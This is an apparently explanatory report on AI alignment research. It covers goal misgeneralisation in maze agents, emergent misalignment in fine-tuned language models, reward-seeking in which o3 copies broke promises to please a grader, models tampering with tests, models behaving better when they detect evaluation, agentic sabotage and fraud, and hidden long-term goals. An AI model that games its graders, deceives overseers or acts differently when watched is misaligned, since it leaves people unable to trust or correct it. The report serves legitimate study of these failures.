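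In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method led to the intended behaviour with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret values did well in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, the methods had nothing to amplify, but ACCEL still succeeded if the researchers allowed edits that could create such levels. Some agents still missed the cheese when it lay in particular spots.

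Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, when one level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising as ordinary training continued past the standard 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) help explain why the length of training matters. They trained an agent in a similar cheese game, with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it could. In a third phase it went directly to the cheese. At each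 change its regret dropped sharply while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. They also prove that a trade-off between regret and complexity governs learning in an idealised learner, and so predict that simple policies with high regret come before complex ones with low regret. Their agent went through a corner-seeking phase even though most of its training contradicted that goal, so stopping training during that phase would have produced an agent that sought the corner instead of the cheese.

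### Why regret is hard to estimate

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. The estimate was the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level, minus its current average. With only three chests in a level, the agent rarely got a high return by luck, so its best return and the estimated regret both stayed low, and the method failed to favour the levels the agent most needed. Editing levels made things worse, because it gave the misleading estimates more influence over which levels were used for training.

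This is logical uncertainty on a small scale. The layout and rules of a level already determine the best possible return, so the estimator has all the facts about the level and lacks only the result of a long calculation. To get exact values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program evaluate 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which is feasible in a small maze. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret cannot be computed in practice in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Practical methods use rough approximations instead, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one example of work on better ones.

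Some researchers now select levels by *learnability*, favouring those the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. It is unclear whether this would prevent goal misgeneralisation. If an agent always ignores the cheese in distinguishing levels, it never solves them, so those levels could score as unlearnable and drop out of training.

### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 requires that training can reach distinguishing levels, but nobody has to know the proxy goal or recognise those levels in advance. A simulator or level generator may supply them if it covers the relevant variation, but a designer who never thought of moving the cheese may build a generator that cannot move it. For situations that no simulator covers, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as agents that ask for help.

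They also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the program can detect whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It is much harder in the code-checking example from the previous section, where the engineer who labels the snippets misses well-hidden faults. If the engineer's verdict serves as the reward, an honest checker has high regret on the deceptive snippets, since it could have scored more by repeating the engineer's mistakes. An adversary would select those snippets, and training on them would make the checker less honest. Because regret-based training gives rare cases more weight, it also amplifies any errors in the reward for those cases.

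The guarantee also depends on the policy being able to observe what kind of level it is in. If it cannot, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

### How earlier goals persist

Developers often train a system in several stages, so each stage starts from the values learned in the previous one. Brown and Young designed their maze agents to study this. They trained one agent to seek each of 12 objects, in three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each with a different red or black object as its second goal. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

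For the tests they added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair defined a test environment, and every agent played 100 mazes in each. As described earlier, one score $s_A$ for each object $A$ was enough to predict 89.7% of an agent's held-out choices, leaving out near ties. The scores determine the probability of each choice:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

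An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any such scores.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The strength of the effect depended on the shape, though. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

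Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that result with over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. Computer images store red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Their apparent preference for colour or shape came largely from which channel they had happened to learn to use.

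This is a reason to be cautious about Brown and Young's individual agents, because each had only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is plausible for averaged results, such as the finding that values from the first stage persist. For instance, an agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds.

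The order of training also mattered a good deal when two goals shared a feature. The agent came to value the shared feature more and the new feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals had no feature in common.

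### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences without observing that agent, knowing only which goals it had trained on. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else.
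2. Represent the agent by ten numbers $w$, and let the value it places on an object be $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly they come to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to others.
3. Simulate training on a goal. The agent's chance of reaching the goal is $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$, and the simulation adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps to increase $p+\tau h(p)$. The term $h(p)$ is highest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the value of the goal from growing without limit.
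4. For a second training stage, repeat the simulation with the new goal, starting from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
5. Predict the agent's choice between two objects. The chance of reaching each is proportional to $e^{v}$ for that object, and the chance of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

The researchers chose $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to match the observed choices as closely as possible. In total, they fitted 57 numbers to the choices of 298 agents. These included 190 extra agents, most of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

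When there is no such distractor, simulated training settles where the value of the goal reaches $1/\tau$. The value of any other object, with features $\phi'$, then changes by

$$\Delta v'=\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_{\text{goal}}\right)\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{T}\phi}$$

where $v_{\text{goal}}$ is the value of the goal before this stage. The bracket measures how much the agent still has to learn, and the fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal. With the fitted numbers, and starting from zero for simplicity, the formula gives these values:

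| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An agent that has learned to reach a red diamond values red. When the goal changes to a red cross, the agent is already partly drawn to it, so it learns less about crosses. The value it places on diamonds hardly falls, because nothing in this training penalises them. Psychologists have a similar model of conditioning in animals, in which a dog that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

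Brown and Young tested the method on kinds of training that were new to it. The next table gives its average prediction error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices. The table also gives the error for a version that considers only the last training stage, a version that ignores the order of stages, and a guess that all outcomes are equally likely.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Full method | Last stage only | Order ignored | Equal chances |
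|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of training histories | The rest | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.368 |
| One stage | Two stages | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.202 | 0.378 |
| No distractor | Distractor | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.158 | 0.366 |

The second row is the most impressive result, because the method had no examples of two-stage training and its error was still half that of an uninformed guess. Predictions got clearly worse when the method ignored the earlier stage, but only slightly worse when it ignored the order. Order effects are therefore real but account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

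On the full data, the method identified the agent's preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, but this fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out the attempts in which the agent reached neither object. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which would not hold for an agent that liked red crosses but disliked other red things and other crosses.

### From small mazes to larger systems

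In small mazes, researchers can repeat training hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Developers cannot train a leading AI model 512 times to see how its values vary, so if a rare seed gave a large model unusual values, they would have no models trained the same way with other seeds to compare it with.

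The percentages from these experiments probably do not apply to other systems. Ordinary training needed ten times as many distinguishing levels in one cheese game as in the other. The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish also depends on how the agent's input represents the objects. To make the failure clearer, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When they encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels.

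Experimenters also chose the likely proxies in advance and built tests to reveal them. Brown and Young could list every relevant feature because they had drawn the objects themselves. No one has such a list for a language model. The maze agents started from random weights, whereas a language model's later training starts from a network that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers therefore have to test language models directly to find out whether early values persist in them the same way.

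The maze experiments also provide little evidence about how bad a failure could be. In the three grid worlds, the worst an agent can do is get a return of zero, the same as if nobody had switched it on, but a system acting in the world can do worse than nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that regret, which compares a system with the best possible one, cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. They propose comparing the system with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which would typically be far worse. If the best possible future scores 1 and a future without the system scores 0.995, a system with a regret of 0.01 would score 0.99, which would satisfy a strict-looking guarantee but leave people worse off than if they had never used it.

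## How values carry over in language models

A maze agent trained on a new goal also came to value other objects of the same colour or shape. In a language model, the effects of training can spread much further. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* finished models, which means training them a little more, on examples of insecure computer code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment. When Betley and colleagues changed only the code's apparent purpose, presenting the same flawed examples as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

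### How one bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues published further evidence of the effect in 2026, and the effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. It also lowered the model's honesty from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure state things they believe to be false.

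Researchers already knew that fine-tuning, even on a little harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a separate problem because the model also behaves badly on prompts far removed from its training data. Emergent misalignment appears in models of different families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusts only a very small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged.

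One explanation for the breadth is that the training adjustments that help most with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. A rival explanation is that the model has already learned from human writing to play many characters, and that the narrow task brings out a bad one.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the second explanation by intervening inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The study found a small set of directions in these activations that existed before any fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that hadn't been trained on the bad data produced misalignment of up to 45.4%, and adding them more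 strongly had a larger effect. Removing the same directions from the weight updates made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the side-effect explanation. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains also made the broad misalignment worse rather than diluting it. This makes sense if each extra domain is further evidence that the character is bad in general.

The Llama experiment also suggests that good values can remain available in a model that no longer acts on them. The researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned model's activations. Honesty on MASK rose to 79.4%, well above the original level, but most of the misalignment remained, with the rate of misaligned answers falling from 40.7% to 24.2%.

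The damage is uneven and partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. The prediction method could help developers anticipate failures, but only in situations that someone has already written down.

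These explanations remain contested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that researchers have proposed them for different models and training set-ups, so nobody can test one against another. Rescoring identical outputs with other judge models or thresholds has also substantially changed the reported rates of misalignment. For example, an answer that scored 40 out of 100 for alignment would count as misaligned if the threshold were 50 but acceptable if it were 30. The usual measure also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, which may lead a model to give dangerous advice by mistake. To separate the two, the benchmark pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour.

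The criticism weakens comparisons between studies more than comparisons within a single study. A different threshold could change the 27.7% figure, but it would not explain why removing a few directions reduced the rate to zero under the same scoring.

### Cheating and pleasing the grader

Developers do not usually train on malicious answers, but they may reward cheating by accident. A model *reward hacks* when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models rewarded for such cheating also became misaligned in situations unlike their training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this happens because such models come to treat the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that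 scores their outputs, as a target separate from doing the task.

*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy in which the training instructions openly permit or request the cheating. A model that cheats is then doing as it was asked, much as the flawed code was appropriate in a security course. Such a model can still generalise badly, according to later work that Højmark and colleagues cite.

A model that wants the grader's approval behaves just like one with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore had to create distinguishing cases. They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. They changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning instead:

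1. They wrote two sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. A large difference in the direction of the grader's supposed preference indicates *reward-seeking*.

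They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but only 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

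The researchers saw a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the difference changed comparatively little, so the later copies were probably not just more easily swayed by documents. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

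The o3 copies had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect.

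If reward-seeking arises, it may be hard to remove. Training on a few levels with the coin moved mostly corrected the CoinRun agents, but a model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward on any training task, however varied the tasks are. When the grader makes a mistake, training favours this model over one with the intended goal, just as flawed feedback favours an evaluation simulator.

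More varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion from a mathematical toy model in which habits specific to one task compete with reasoning about reward. For illustration, suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps. With ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them gets about 100 steps of reinforcement, and with 100 kinds it gets about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000 steps either way. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking prevails over the task-specific habits even if it is very rare at the start.

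Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general theory. Its *trait selection decomposition* formally measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This might explain the Olmo result if Olmo's reinforcement learning was less varied than o3's, but a single failed replication cannot establish that.

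### Training that spreads good behaviour

If a few bad examples can change a model's general character, good ones might do the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and it then did better on several other alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on it for 100 steps. The model improved in domains it had not been trained on and on separate alignment tests. It was also more resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona.

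The same method had much weaker effects on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. So the success on GPT-OSS-20B is good evidence that beneficial traits can generalise, but it doesn't show that the method works reliably on every model.

Another approach is to describe the intended character to the model and explain the reasons behind it. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, described earlier, showed that the explanation a model has read can determine how it generalises from identical examples. A 2025 experiment on hidden objectives suggests that a description can also produce behaviour that training never rewarded. Researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about an imaginary type of AI that flatters its reward model, then trained it to show some of the traits in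 the documents. The model also showed the others. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, proposes using this mechanism for good traits. Developers would describe all the properties they want, train the ones that are easiest to check and hope the model acquires the rest. The experiment used a bad character, so it is unclear whether a good one would transfer as readily, and developers could not confirm the transfer of traits they cannot check.

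The broadest evidence that fixes can transfer comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), power-seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

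The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

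For each failure, the researchers also held out one benchmark that the agents did not know about. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations where another AI invented new scenarios to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been important, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

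Chen and colleagues then set Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

Some side effects may have gone undetected, because the ability tests could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the main runs. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which seems to have made o3 more sensitive to its grader. Such gains do not always carry over to production models. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude instances dramatically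 outperformed human researchers on an alignment problem, but the winning method had no effect when Anthropic tried it on its production models.

### Known failures and unprecedented situations

A held-out test measures a failure that someone has already identified. For power-seeking, Chen and colleagues tested on held-out text-adventure games from the same collection that supplied the training targets. For privacy, they held back questions about one European regulation. The held-out test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing, differed more from training because it moved from text tasks to an agent using tools. In all these cases, someone knew in advance what good behaviour looked like and could score it, which isn't true for the adviser facing an unfamiliar disease, described at the start of this report.

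Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated researchers have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. New kinds of failure keep turning up. A year after the blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more from tests of leading models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

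Developers also look for failures in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out three approaches and where each falls short: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which someone deliberately tries to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI also uses deployment simulation, a method between fixed tests and monitoring that takes the openings of real conversations and has a new model continue them. OpenAI explains that this method represents only risks that are common enough in current use. Fixed tests can cover extremely rare behaviour, but they target risks that people have already seen or predicted, so both methods can miss a situation that is rare and unforeseen.

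The simulations also become less accurate as use changes. OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations two to three years old, could predict how often models misbehave today. The predictions were useful overall but worsened most where current use differed most from those conversations, especially in technical work and agentic tasks. Models are also most likely to encounter new situations in these areas.

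### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The worry is that models behave better when they detect a test.

The evidence on whether language models' values carry over to new situations is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 had cheated far less than other models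 across a set of tasks like this one, but it still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar moments of real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, shifting performance one way if the stated purpose was correct and the other way if it was wrong. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

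A safety score can therefore be too high or too low. The second result is also relevant to unfamiliar situations outside tests, because a model must form some view of what is happening before it can apply any values.

Looking inside a model can show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses Claude Mythos 5.2 as its main example. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal states and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

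### Well aligned so far

Despite these problems, many researchers think that current models are fairly well aligned. OpenAI measures how consistently its models follow its Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than expected.

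Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned". Asked to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each reach after ideal reflection, Hubinger would probably pick Claude's, though it would be close. Hubinger remains very worried because the current method depends on people reading transcripts, spotting bad behaviour and training against it, which stops working once models do things too complex for people to follow. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet.

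In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways in which training might produce a model with bad values, and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. One was that learning to predict human text might be enough by itself to produce such a model. Hubinger put the probability of catastrophe from this at 5–10%, but had lowered it to 1–5% by late 2025 because larger models trained this way still did not turn into agents with goals of their own.

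Reinforcement learning might also bring out a misaligned persona, a possibility Hubinger had put at 10–15%. This has happened, but so far these personas have been easy to detect, partly because they tend to write out their plans. Hubinger expects that to change. A weak model can imitate a villainous AI from fiction better than it can imitate a real superintelligence, so training on difficult tasks does little to encourage it to imitate a real one. A stronger model could do well on those tasks by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would, and a misaligned character of this kind would be much better at hiding. The persona experiments support the idea that training selects among characters a model can already play, but they do not show that more capable models will settle on more dangerous ones. The recent results on test awareness suggest that bad behaviour is becoming harder to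 find with behavioural tests alone.

The largest figure, 20–25%, was for training on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long period, such as running a company. Such tasks reward acquiring resources and influence, and doing them well may require an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. An agent with the wrong goals would then have a reason to behave well during training so that it could keep those goals until after deployment. Since its behaviour would earn full reward, training would not correct its goals.

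In late 2025 Hubinger thought developers had done too little training of this kind to test the argument, so the good behaviour of models up to then was weak evidence against it. The danger of such training would depend on how much of it is needed before long-term goals displace the mostly benign character a model learned from human writing. Hubinger proposes building small models with this problem so that researchers can study it while knowing which goals they put in.

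## What happens when an agent searches for extreme outcomes

In the coin and cheese experiments, researchers created the new situation by moving an object, but an agent can also create one itself. Suppose it compares a huge number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Ordinary plans mostly get ordinary scores, so the chosen plan will probably be strange, and it may take the world into a state that random change would almost never produce.

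Even simple search methods can find solutions that their designers did not foresee. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator if it had worked from an abstract model of a circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Soares calls this the problem of *unforeseen maximums*. Designers can check that the best outcome they have imagined is good, but an outcome they never imagined may score higher.

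### The happy-looking figures

Soares illustrates the problem with a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later acknowledged to be flawed. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then having a more intelligent system produce as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares places the possible outcomes in a space with three axes:

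1. the number of human-shaped objects that look happy
2. the average size of those objects
3. their average moral worth

Nearly all human experience comes from a small region of this space, where the objects are people up to about two metres tall. There, more happy-looking objects means more happy people. But a given amount of matter can make far more small figures than large ones, and the smallest device that can imitate a smile has little moral worth. A system that maximises the number of happy-looking objects therefore fills the world with tiny versions of the animatronic figures described earlier. Ambiguous training data may have given the system the wrong goal, but that goal would do little harm if it stayed in the familiar region.

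Soares compares this to linear programming, where a weighted sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the region of possible solutions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a problem if people care about one of those variables. In Soares's example $n$ is 3 and $k$ is 1. Size and moral worth go to extremes because making figures larger or giving them moral worth uses matter that could make more figures. Without that trade-off, the system would have no reason to change either variable.

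Soares objects that each patch rules out one bad outcome while the system goes on maximising the same number. If the designers insist on real humans, the system might drug those humans. If the designers then forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

### A proxy that works up to a point

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn Russell's point into a mathematical model. In their example, a recommendation system affects four things its designers care about: advertising revenue $A$, quality of engagement $B$, diversity of content $C$ and community well-being $D$. The true value is the sum of all four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by the constraint

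$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100$$

The designers find $C$ and $D$ too hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise $A+B$. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point. Along this path, $A$ equals $B$, $C$ equals $D$, and no attribute can fall below zero. The last column shows what would happen if the true value were the product of the four attributes instead of their sum.

| $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Proxy $A+B$ | True value as a sum | True value as a product |
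|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 369 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 625 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | 504 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 49 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 | 0 |

A designer who had only seen proxy scores between 2 and 10 would think the proxy excellent, because the true value rose whenever the proxy did. Beyond 10 the true value falls, and it falls fastest at the end. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the true value from 16 to 14.1, below where it started. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, they got the same rise and fall whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

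They also prove two general results. First, if the system settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out ends up at its minimum. How bad that is depends on how low the minimum is. The second result assumes that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the true value stays above a given level. Under that assumption, the search will eventually push the true value down to any level, however low, if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

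### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* failure occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Choosing the option with the highest score then selects partly for noise that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play well, but not as well as their height suggests. Similarly, if an agent picks the plan with the highest rough estimate, the result will tend to be worse than estimated.

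In *extremal* failure, the search reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may leave out something that makes little difference in ordinary cases but matters in extreme ones. Or the relationship may change at some threshold, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure and the reading is too low.

*Causal* failure happens when someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

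*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The failures in this section are mainly extremal. The recommendation proxy was always too simple because it left out losses that were small at first. Soares's example is closer to a threshold, because a happy-looking object below a certain size can't be a person. An agent can use what it knows about the noise to correct for regressional failure by discounting high scores. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range may contain no sign of it.

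A search can also be useless without being harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of the search depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. If huge errors are extremely rare, the highest-scoring options are mostly good ones that the proxy slightly overrates. If huge errors are more common, they determine which options score highest, and further optimisation can make things worse.

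### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, drew a much stronger conclusion about human values in general. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. The argument has three premises:

1. Human values have many parts, and no simple formula generates them all.
2. A powerful agent whose goal leaves out one part will push that part to an extreme.
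3. Losing a single part can destroy nearly all the value.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether it had really done so. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee lasting curiosity, because most agents would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

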